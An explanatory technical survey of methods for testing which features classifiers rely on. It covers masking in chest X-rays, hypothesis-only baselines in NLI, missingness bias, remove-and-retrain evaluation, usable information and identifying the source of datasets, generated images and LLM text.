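The most detailed study of region masking concerns chest X-rays. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used 93,203 X-rays from the PadChest dataset and trained networks to detect five conditions. They made five versions of each image:

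- the full image;
- the image without the lungs, removed along their exact outline;
- the image without the rectangle around the lungs;
- only the lungs, cut out along their exact outline;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

A separate DenseNet-121 was trained on each version. Networks trained and tested without the rectangle reached AUCs of at least 0.74 on every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. The masked-image networks beat it on all five conditions, so they must have used more than these three facts.

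Some of the evidence left after masking could be legitimate. The heart stays visible when the mask follows the lungs exactly, and fluid around the lungs may lie outside the outline. But a radiology resident who looked at masked images found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart, and both were in images with the exact mask. This was only one reader, but the result suggests that the networks mostly used something that doctors do not.

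Sourget and colleagues also took a network trained on full images and tested it on masked ones without retraining it. It did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. This suggests that it relied heavily on the surroundings, but the lungs-only images were also the least like its training images. Their internal representations had an average similarity of 0.76 to those of the full images, compared with 0.90 for images with the lungs hidden. The large black area may have caused part of the drop in performance.

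On X-rays from another dataset, the networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63, as expected if they had learned a shortcut specific to PadChest. This evidence is weakened because networks trained on exact cut-outs of the lungs did about as badly, at 0.53 to 0.60, and because the new X-rays were unmasked, so every network trained on masked images was tested on an unfamiliar kind of input.

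In eye photographs, by contrast, hiding the relevant region removed nearly all the usable information. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Networks trained with the disc hidden had AUCs of 0.58 when the mask matched its outline and 0.44 when the mask was a rectangle, compared with 0.68 for networks trained on full images and 0.78 for those trained only on the disc. Networks that saw the disc could still have used a shortcut within it, such as its overall size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

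### Covering the premise

In natural language inference, the tester can hide the premise and keep the hypothesis. The hypothesis "Alice sat" follows from the premise "Alice sat while Bob stood" but conflicts with "Bob sat while Alice stood", so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the label, just as x₂ alone doesn't in the XOR example. A classifier trained only on hypotheses is called a *hypothesis-only baseline*.

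Two groups tested this. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier whose only inputs are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, adapted the InferSent network. The table shows both classifiers' accuracy on SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and on MultiNLI, which covers several kinds of text. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" one, with different kinds.

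| Dataset | Always the most common label | fastText | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The clues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one sentence for each label. For contradictions, they often used negation words or described an incompatible activity such as sleeping. For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or cause, and for entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues point out that the example in the SNLI instructions did the same, turning two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

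These results show that a classifier could use the clues, but not how much ordinary classifiers relied on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into those fastText got right and those it got wrong. The best of three networks that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI examples and 72.7% on the second. The researchers conclude that such networks rely heavily on the clues. That seems right, but the network must also have used the premise a good deal, because 72.7% is far above guessing on examples where the clues tend to point to the wrong label.

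Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six their network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The other four may still contain clues. They are the smallest, with about 10,000 examples or fewer, and the network may have had too little data to learn from.

A classifier that is accurate without the premise also isn't always relying on a nuisance. Poliak and colleagues note that it may use knowledge of the world. For example, "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" is implausible whatever the premise is, so a reader could reasonably lean towards "not entailed".

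Later work found the same problem with newer classifiers and data. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a small ELECTRA network scored 69.4% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) replaced the crowd workers with language models and found that classifiers could still predict labels from the hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models probably share writing patterns that differ from people's.

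*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists the words that a hypothesis-only classifier relied on. "Not", "nobody", "no" and "never" again indicated contradiction, with an average confidence of 0.84. The clues for the other labels were weaker, at 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment. They also seem less stable, since "outside" indicated neutral here but entailment in 2018.

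### Choosing a corruption by where the nuisance lies

A corruption can reveal only the nuisances it preserves. The table compares masking with shuffling for nuisances in different parts of the input. It assumes the image mask covers the object or organ, and that the shuffled patches and n-grams are small.

| Where the nuisance lies | Example | Masking | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a fixed place outside the object | Hospital code in the corner of an X-ray | Keeps it | Loses its position and breaks up the characters |
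| In a large shape outside the object | A dog that often appears with cows | Keeps it | Destroys its shape |
| In colour or texture around the object | Skin tone around a lesion | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| In fine texture over the whole image | Scanner noise | Keeps it outside the mask | Keeps it |
| Inside the object's region | Chest drain | Removes it | Keeps fragments of it |
| In single words of the hypothesis | "Nobody" | Keeps it | Keeps it |
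| In longer phrases of the hypothesis | "to catch a stick" | Keeps it | Breaks it up |
| In the words that the two sentences share | Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | Removes it | Keeps it |

According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier can learn to use the hospital code instead of the lungs and then fail without warning at a new hospital.

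Masking the chest is the wrong way to test whether a classifier relies on chest drains. Doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the X-ray predicts the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network's AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. A mask over the chest hides the drain along with the lung, so a low score on masked images would wrongly suggest that the classifier did not rely on drains.

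Word overlap is the equivalent problem in text. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, a classifier that answers "entailment" for all such hypotheses will be right about 96% of the time. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this pattern because it isn't given the premise. Puli and colleagues make the same point about HANS, a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on overlap. HANS also includes hypotheses that copy a continuous run of words from the premise, and shuffling breaks up any run longer than n words.

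If the tester doesn't know where the nuisance is, it makes sense to use both methods. A high score under either is informative, but a low score may only mean that the method removed the nuisance.

### The outline of the mask

A mask that follows an object's outline removes the object's pixels but leaves a hole of the same shape. A network could still recognise a gull from its silhouette after a mask has blacked out every pixel of the bird.

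Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with information theory. They were studying methods that rank pixels by importance, which researchers often test by deleting the top-ranked pixels, but the argument applies to any mask. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after masking and filling. I(A; B) is the amount of information that A gives about B. Then

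I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the class information in the altered image. The first term on the right is the class information from the visible pixels, which is the part the tester wants. The second is the class information in the mask's shape and position. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image, and it is zero if the hole is plainly visible.

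Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally likely, and the mask covers the object in black. The visible pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask's position reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The third is 0. The altered image therefore still contains the full bit, and a classifier trained on such images can be right every time even though the object is hidden.

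A rectangle fitted to an object hides its outline but not its width, height or position. This would be a poor way to hide an enlarged heart, because a rectangle fitted to a wide heart is also wide. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a network may associate a rectangle with classes such as "box" or "crate". A square of the same size and position in every image reveals nothing about the class, since the mask M never varies and I(C; M) is 0. However, it hides more of the background and may miss part of an object that is large or off-centre.

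The size of a mask can affect a classifier's score even when its shape doesn't. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for either only the healthy eyes or only the eyes with glaucoma. For the network trained on the disc alone, even the smallest enlargement could raise the AUC to 1.0, which means perfect separation of the two groups. A larger mask also showed this network more tissue around the disc, so size may not be the only cause, but the test shows that a small difference in masking can strongly affect a score.

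One control is to train a classifier on the masks alone, as black-and-white pictures. Any accuracy above chance measures the leak. A second control, from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the object's mask with a broken-up version whose shape should reveal little about the class. If accuracy is higher with the intact mask, the network is probably using the mask's shape. Among the methods compared there, *layer masking* depended least on shape. It suppresses the hidden region's influence within the network's layers.

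Rong and colleagues instead try to make the mask hard to detect. Their method, ROAD, fills each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD scores alongside the standard ones because of this leak. Filling from neighbours probably works better for scattered pixels than for a whole bird, where it would leave a large smooth patch.

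### Missingness bias

A blank region is also unfamiliar to a network trained on ordinary images, and the network may respond to the blank itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this *missingness bias*. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran a trained ResNet-50 on the altered images. As they blacked out more squares, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". With a quarter of the image hidden, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original object. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first.

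When a tester covers the background of a photograph with black squares, the squares themselves can change the network's prediction. If the new prediction is "crossword puzzle", the squares are a more likely cause of the change than the network's reliance on the background.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a more dangerous version in medicine. Their network correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but answered "healthy" after they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class before and after masking:

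bias = Σ_c q(c) log( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of clean images that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after masking. If the network labels half of the clean scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A bias of 0 means the shares have not changed.

This score suits masks placed at random, but not masks that cover the object. If a mask hides every tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, so the shares should change. The score can also be 0 when many individual answers change but the changes balance out.

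To avoid the blank regions that masking creates, which a classifier may react to, Jain and colleagues used vision transformers, where each square of the image carries a code for its position. The tester can therefore leave out the hidden squares entirely. A small transformer tested this way mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. The transformer also did much better than the ResNet when the squares were merely blacked out, so leaving them out accounts for only part of the improvement.

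*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and claims that squares can be discarded without causing missingness bias. That claim is probably too strong in general. Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in support for missing inputs sometimes made the bias worse, though their clearest cases were decision-tree models for tables of patient data, not transformers. The outline also still leaks when squares are discarded, because the position codes show which ones are missing.

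Another remedy is to train the network on masked images. When Jain and colleagues removed half of the squares during training, the ResNet's predictions became much more stable. But the retrained network may not behave like the original. It can also learn to use information in the mask's outline, so outline leakage is mainly a problem for tests that retrain the network, while missingness bias mainly affects tests of a fixed model.

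Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output scores. They replace s, the list of scores with one for each class, with Ws + b, and choose the numbers in W and b so that answers on masked images match the network's answers on clean ones. With two classes, they fit only six numbers. The correction often matched or beat retraining, though retraining gave the lowest bias on the brain scans.

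If their correction were fitted on masks that cover the object, it would learn to recover the original answer from whatever was left visible, possibly including the background. The test would then no longer show what the original network does without the object. It is safer to fit the correction on random masks and then apply it to the mask of interest.

This bias also affects text. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical questions with a placeholder and tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Even after retraining, the bias was 0.170 and 0.152 on the two sets of questions, compared with less than 0.03 on all three sets of images. Hypothesis-only baselines mostly avoid the problem because researchers train them without premises from the start, but a classifier trained on pairs would still be affected if given an empty premise.

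### What to put in the hole

The choice of fill can change the conclusion of a test. LIME hides random parts of an image to find which ones matter, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the parts it picked out with different colours agreed barely more than random choices would.

| Fill | Advantage | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Simple, and removes the content | Unfamiliar, with a visible outline |
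| Average colour of the dataset | Less contrast with most images | Barely changes pixels that were already close to the average |
| Random colour for each pixel | Removes the content and any smooth surface | Adds fine detail that the original didn't have |
| Blur | Looks more natural | Can leave the object recognisable |
| Values from neighbouring pixels, with noise | Makes the mask harder to detect | May leave a smooth patch in a large hole |
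| Background made by an image generator | Can look like an ordinary photograph | Costly, and may add misleading content |
| No fill, with the squares left out | No blank region | Needs a suitable network, and missing positions still show the shape |

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes the faults of the average colour, random values and blur. Jain and colleagues found that average and random colours caused much the same bias as black. Blur caused less bias, but it is a poor way to hide an object because the researchers could still roughly identify the objects in fully blurred photographs.

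A generator comes closest to replacing the bird with plausible background, but it might draw another bird in a bird-shaped hole. If it was trained on photographs in which gulls mostly appear over water, it might also add water around a gull that was on land. The tester should inspect a sample of the filled images and report the generator used.

### Random crops and added noise

Random cropping and added noise also remove information, but neither targets the features that carry meaning. Puli and colleagues use both as baselines to check whether a corruption has to be chosen for the task.

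A random crop keeps only one part of the image. The crops used here cover at least 8% of the image, or about 63 pixels on a side for a square crop. In a photo of a bird on water, one crop may contain the whole bird and little background, while another contains only water. Masking the centre always removes the same area, so it reliably hides a bird in the middle of the image. Developers often train on random crops because the label usually still applies to them, so cropping is a poor way to remove the labelled object.

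Gaussian noise changes every pixel by an independent random amount. It hides fine detail first, because ordinary photographs have most of their power in coarse patterns while the noise is equally strong at every frequency. A network can also average the noise away over large areas. The strongest noise that Puli and colleagues used had a variance of 4. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this noise typically shifts a single pixel by about 2 (the standard deviation), which makes the pixel useless by itself, but it shifts the average over a block of 28 × 28 pixels by only about 0.07. Broad areas of colour such as sky or forest can survive the noise, but so can the rough shape of a large bird.

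## Training a new classifier on corrupted inputs

A classifier trained on normal images and one trained on corrupted images can perform very differently on the same corrupted images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs labelled 76.7% of the normal photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New ResNet-50s trained on altered photographs labelled 63.5% of the altered ones correctly.

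The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough for a new classifier to reach most of the original accuracy. The first network probably failed because its training images looked nothing like the corrupted ones, a mismatch between training and test inputs that researchers call *distribution shift*. A tester who ran only the fixed-model test might conclude instead that the missing pixels held almost all the information about the objects.

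### What each test can prove

When accuracy drops in a fixed-model test, the network may have relied on the removed feature, or the corrupted inputs may have been too unlike its training data. Missingness bias and the artificial edges between shuffled patches are examples of the second problem. Training a new network on corrupted inputs largely avoids this problem. A high score then shows that the surviving features can predict the label, but not that the original network used them, since it may have found more predictive features in the clean inputs.

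A high score in a fixed-model test is easier to interpret. The network can evidently label the inputs without the removed feature, even though these inputs are unfamiliar. It may still use that feature when present, as CLIP and related models seem to do with shape.

A low score after retraining can also show what the original network relied on. On balanced Waterbirds, classifiers trained on finely shuffled images reached at most 58%, while the one trained on whole images reached 86%. If 58% is the best this kind of network can do with the features that survive shuffling, the 86% network must have used something that the shuffle destroyed. This assumes that training on the shuffled images worked about as well as it could, since poor training would produce a low score even if the surviving features were good enough.

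### The dispute over retraining

Much of the argument about retraining comes from research on *feature attribution*, the methods that rank pixels by importance. Hooker and colleagues objected to testing these methods by deleting the top-ranked pixels, because distribution shift might cause the fall in accuracy. They proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") instead:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
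2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

If a method finds the important pixels, removing them should lower a newly trained classifier's accuracy more than removing random ones. The basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested did no better than choosing pixels at random. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since they trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

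Hooker and colleagues also tested retraining on artificial data, where they knew the correct ranking of the inputs by importance. Each example had 16 numbers, of which only four depended on the label. They deliberately used the worst ranking, with the 12 uninformative numbers at the top, and deleted numbers in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the uninformative numbers. With retraining, it stayed level until they started deleting the four informative ones. They conclude that only retraining revealed that the ranking was bad.

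The fixed-model test did detect something real, though, because the original model used the 12 uninformative numbers. All 16 numbers contained a shared random disturbance about ten times as strong as the signal. The best-fitting linear model uses the 12 uninformative numbers to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The retrained model could do without them because it could cancel the disturbance by giving the four informative numbers new weights. In this example, retraining was therefore necessary to test whether a linear model needed the deleted numbers, since the fixed-model test measured only whether one particular model used them.

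Jain and colleagues raise the same objection for image networks, and describe the retrained network as only a surrogate for the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that removing an input may not lower accuracy if another input carries the same information. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests that this redundancy may explain its own ROAR results, because combinations of other variables could replace most of the ones removed.

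Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution method can get a good ROAR score even if its output contains no information about the model. Suppose the label is the first of two coin flips. One method marks the first flip for half of the inputs and the second for the rest, depending on which one the model relies on. A classifier retrained without the marked flips can be right 75% of the time. Another method always marks the first flip, whatever the model does. Removing that flip lowers the retrained classifier's accuracy to 50%, so this method gets the better ROAR score.

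The same thing happens with real images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, the variant that makes masks harder to detect. Song and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the removed area, and they tested that explanation with masks made without using the network. The table gives accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, where guessing gives 0.5%.

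| Share of pixels removed | Scattered at random | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The share of pixels that a corruption changes is a poor measure of how much information it removes. Removing half of an image's pixels in a scattered pattern loses little information, because the missing pixels look much like their remaining neighbours, but a rectangle of the same area can hide a bird's whole head.

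*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) proposes avoiding both complaints by training the original network on altered inputs from the start, instead of training a second network, so that such inputs are familiar at test time. This works if the tester can choose how the network is trained, but it changes the network under study. Training on shuffled patches, for instance, would teach it to classify images without global shape, which is the ability the tester wants to measure.

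*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still calls ROAR one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for distribution shift. The objections are serious if we want to know what a particular network relies on, but matter much less if we want to know what a dataset contains. Semantic corruptions raise both questions.

### Usable information

The accuracy of a classifier retrained on corrupted inputs depends on the network as well as on the inputs. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make this dependence explicit in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Under Shannon's standard measure, mutual information, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are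 nearly useless to anyone else.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of models, such as all the classifiers that one network design can represent:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) over all f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to the correct label y given input x, and ∅ is an empty input. The first line measures the best model's uncertainty about the label without the input, and the second measures it with the input. The difference is the *usable information* in bits. If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

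Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate it by training two networks, one on the real inputs and one on empty ones, and comparing them on held-out examples. They also define a score for each example:

PVI = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g is the network trained on empty inputs and g′ the one trained on real inputs. PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and its average over the examples is the usable information.

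Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of two kinds of bird, so a network trained on empty inputs gives each label a probability of 0.5. We train another network on shuffled images and test it on four of them.

| Shuffled image | Probability given to the right label | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.74 |
| Average | – | 0.22 |

The network labels three of the four images correctly, but the shuffled images contain only 0.22 of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. The negative value for the fourth image means that the network would have predicted its label better without the image as input.

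Measuring in bits also accounts for unequal label frequencies. If 77% of images show landbirds, a classifier that always answers "landbird" is 77% accurate, but the usable information is 0 because the label's uncertainty is 0.78 bits with or without the image.

The same inputs can contain different amounts of usable information for different models. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they differ. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, and the best it can do here is give both labels a probability of 0.5, so the pairs contain 0 bits of usable information for it. They contain 1 bit for a classifier that can multiply the two numbers, because the product is −1 exactly when they differ. If we give the linear classifier the product instead of the pair, it also gets 1 bit. Processing an input can therefore add usable information, even though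 it can never add Shannon information.

A claim that a corruption has "removed" a feature is incomplete unless it specifies which models can no longer detect that feature. The formal definition of a semantic corruption requires statistical independence, which means that no model, however powerful, can recover the feature. Retraining a classifier on corrupted inputs tests only one network design with a limited amount of training data. Even if a small network scores at chance on shuffled patches, a larger one might still reassemble them.

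Estimates of usable information also become less reliable as the family of models grows more complex, so a larger network isn't always better for measuring it. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language networks on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, the estimates were at their lowest, although accuracy had fallen only slightly. The networks' probabilities for the correct labels had dropped long before their predictions became wrong. A tester should therefore stop training before overfitting begins and report accuracy alongside the estimate in bits.

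Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared inputs before and after various transformations. Word order made little difference to how difficult SNLI was for the networks. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, just 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use. Both results concern what BERT can learn from the data, so they don't show which words a particular hate-speech detector relies on.

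*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one input adds beyond another. For a photograph and a copy with its patches shuffled, it would measure how much information the arrangement of the patches adds for a given kind of network.

### Which dataset an image came from

Retrained tests are most useful when the question is about the data. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used them to study what distinguishes three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. For each transformation of the images, they trained a new small ConvNeXt to identify which collection an image came from, using a million images from each.

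| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| High-pass filtered, greyscale | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects only | 73.2% |
| Low-pass filtered, greyscale | 70.4% |
| Pixels shuffled, same order for every image | 58.5% |
| Pixels shuffled in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Shuffling patches of 16 pixels barely lowered accuracy from the original 82.0%, so small patches are nearly sufficient to identify the collection. Outlines alone, without colour or surface texture, still gave 73.2%. The information is therefore redundant, as with race in chest X-rays, and a network trained on original images could be using any mixture of these clues.

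Accuracy falls to 52.2% when the pixels are shuffled, which is still 19 points above guessing. Most of that margin comes from average colour, which gives 15 points by itself, mainly because YFCC images are darker than the others. Both figures may be too low, because Zeng and colleagues randomly altered the brightness and contrast of the training images in both cases, which would make colour a less reliable clue.

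Shuffling pixels in a fixed order removes no Shannon information, but it makes most of the information unusable to a ConvNeXt. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.5% because a ConvNeXt combines neighbouring pixels, and the shuffle had scattered them. A fully connected network has no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled images.

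### Which program made an image

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* applies the same approach to image generators. The researchers gave four open-source generators identical prompts based on the ImageNet categories, so a picture's subject couldn't reveal which one made it. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch to identify the generator, using 12,800 images for training and 3,200 images of other categories for testing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

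| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 100.00% |
| Shuffled patches, 32 pixels wide | 99.43% |
| Shuffled patches, 16 pixels wide | 97.02% |
| Shuffled patches, 8 pixels wide | 92.49% |
| Reduced to 8 × 8 pixels | 99.21% |
| Reduced to 2 × 2 pixels | 84.74% |

A classifier can usually identify an image's source even when the image is reduced to four coloured pixels. People choosing between two generators were right only 62.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. As a control, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on randomly assigned labels. It scored 26.4% on the test images, close to guessing, so the classifiers' high scores don't come from a fault in the procedure.

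The smaller patches may also have been harder to learn from. The training set was small, and the researchers did not enlarge it with random alterations. A network trained on more examples might have done better on the 8-pixel patches, so the drop from 99.43% to 92.49% is an upper limit on the information lost.

The study also included both kinds of test on the same data. The researchers computed 225 properties of each image and divided them into seven groups. A small network trained on all 225 properties scored 99.84%. For the retrained test, they trained a new network on each group alone. For the fixed-model test, they kept the original network and swapped the values of one group between test images.

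| Group of properties | New network, this group only | Original network, this group swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 99.76% | 89.51% |
| Frequency | 99.67% | 99.31% |
| Residual and noise | 99.33% | 96.60% |
| Spatial organisation | 95.20% | 99.20% |
| Edges and sharpness | 94.41% | 99.68% |
| Colour | 93.28% | 96.36% |
| Tone | 91.27% | 98.85% |

The frequency properties alone are enough to identify the generator almost every time, yet the full network hardly relied on them. Someone who ran only the retrained test might have concluded that frequency was the network's main clue. Texture was also enough to identify the generator, and it did matter to the network, though some of the 10-point drop in the texture test may come from the unfamiliar combinations that swapping creates. Those combinations can't explain why the drop for frequency was small.

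### Which language model wrote a text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which language model had written a response. They used three groups of models: five chat systems from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; four smaller models trained to follow instructions; and the *base* versions of those four, which had no such training. They used 10,000 responses from each model for training and 1,000 for testing.

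| Text given to the classifier | Chat systems | Instruction-trained models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Words then shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only 5 to 7 points once the punctuation and formatting were removed. The models differ in how often they use particular words, even common ones such as "the" and "and". A simple classifier using only single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat systems.

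Shuffling the letters lowered accuracy far more, to 39.1% for the five chat systems. That is nearly twice the guessing rate, though Sun and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The three groups scored almost the same on shuffled letters, but their guessing rates differ, so the margin over guessing is 19 points for the chat systems and about 14 for the others. Letter frequencies hardly differed between the chat systems, so part of their margin may come from response length, which shuffling preserves.

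How much shuffling letters hurts performance also depends on the classifier, which was a fine-tuned language model that takes tokens as input. A program that only counted letters might do better or worse on the same text.

Word choice is enough to identify which chat system wrote a response, but classifiers can also use other evidence. When another language model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese, new classifiers trained on the results still reached over 91% accuracy, so the content and organisation of a response must also reveal its source. These scores don't measure how much the classifier trained on the original text relied on word choice or on content and organisation.

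### Training on shuffled patches to detect generated images

These studies used classifiers trained on corrupted inputs to measure something. *When Semantics Regulate* (Chu, You and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a classifier on shuffled images to make it better at telling generated images from real photographs. A detector trained on one generator's images may learn which scenes that generator tends to produce, and then fail on images from another generator.

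Detecting generated images reverses the roles that shape and texture have in Waterbirds. The detector should use the fine traces left by the generating program and ignore the content of the scene. Shuffling patches breaks up the scene but leaves those traces intact.

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on photographs and on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested it on eight generators. Its average accuracy was 81.7% when trained on normal images and 90.1% when trained on shuffled ones. Both figures apparently come from a version that left CLIP's last layers unchanged. When they trained those layers too, shuffling raised accuracy on unfamiliar generators from 68% to 84%.

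Four other detectors got worse or failed to learn when trained on shuffled images. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions, which gave it an organised representation of image content before it saw any shuffled patches. They argue that networks without this training depend on layout, which shuffling removes.

This explanation doesn't fit all four detectors, because Chu and colleagues say that one of them, AIDE, is also built on CLIP. They also fine-tuned their CLIP network with a method that changes only a small number of parameters, which could have protected it from the damage that shuffling did to the other networks. To separate the two explanations, they would have to train those networks with the same method.

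The effect of patch size is irregular too. One version of CLIP averaged 85.7% across two benchmarks at size 14 but 77.7% at size 16. Chu and colleagues explain that small sizes leave too much of the scene intact and large ones destroy the generator's traces. This makes sense if the sizes are the number of patches along each side, but it would be backwards if they were pixel widths.

If only one network design is retrained on corrupted inputs, a low score is weak evidence that the corruption removed the relevant features. A network that can't learn from shuffled patches, for example, will score badly on them even when they contain enough information to identify a generated image.

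### Running both tests

A tester who wants to know both what the data contain and what a classifier uses can combine the two tests:

1. Train several classifiers on clean inputs from different random starting points, and measure their accuracy on clean test inputs.
2. Run the same classifiers on corrupted test inputs. Include a control for artefacts, such as the lines between patches without the shuffle.
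3. Train new classifiers with the same design, starting point and settings on corrupted inputs. Draw a new random corruption each time an input comes up.
4. Test the new classifiers on corrupted inputs that they haven't seen in any form.
5. Compare every score with guessing and with always choosing the most common label.
6. If the new classifiers score near chance, repeat steps 3 and 4 with a stronger design before concluding that the information is gone.

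In the next table, "high" means well above the better of the two baselines in step 5, and "low" means close to it. The table applies only if the original classifier does well on clean inputs.

| Original classifier on corrupted inputs | New classifier on corrupted inputs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The surviving features predict the label, and the original classifier can use them. |
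| Low | High | The surviving features predict the label. The original classifier either depends on what was removed or can't cope with the unfamiliar inputs. |
| Low | Low | Classifiers of this kind learn little from what survives, so the original must use something that the corruption removed. |
| High | Low | Training the new classifier probably went wrong. |

Two high scores are a warning only if the features that survive the corruption are nuisances. We should expect high scores for satellite images, where texture is part of the meaning. For birds, the next step is to test the original classifier on pictures where the background points to the wrong label, because a classifier that can use the background may not rely on it when the bird is visible.

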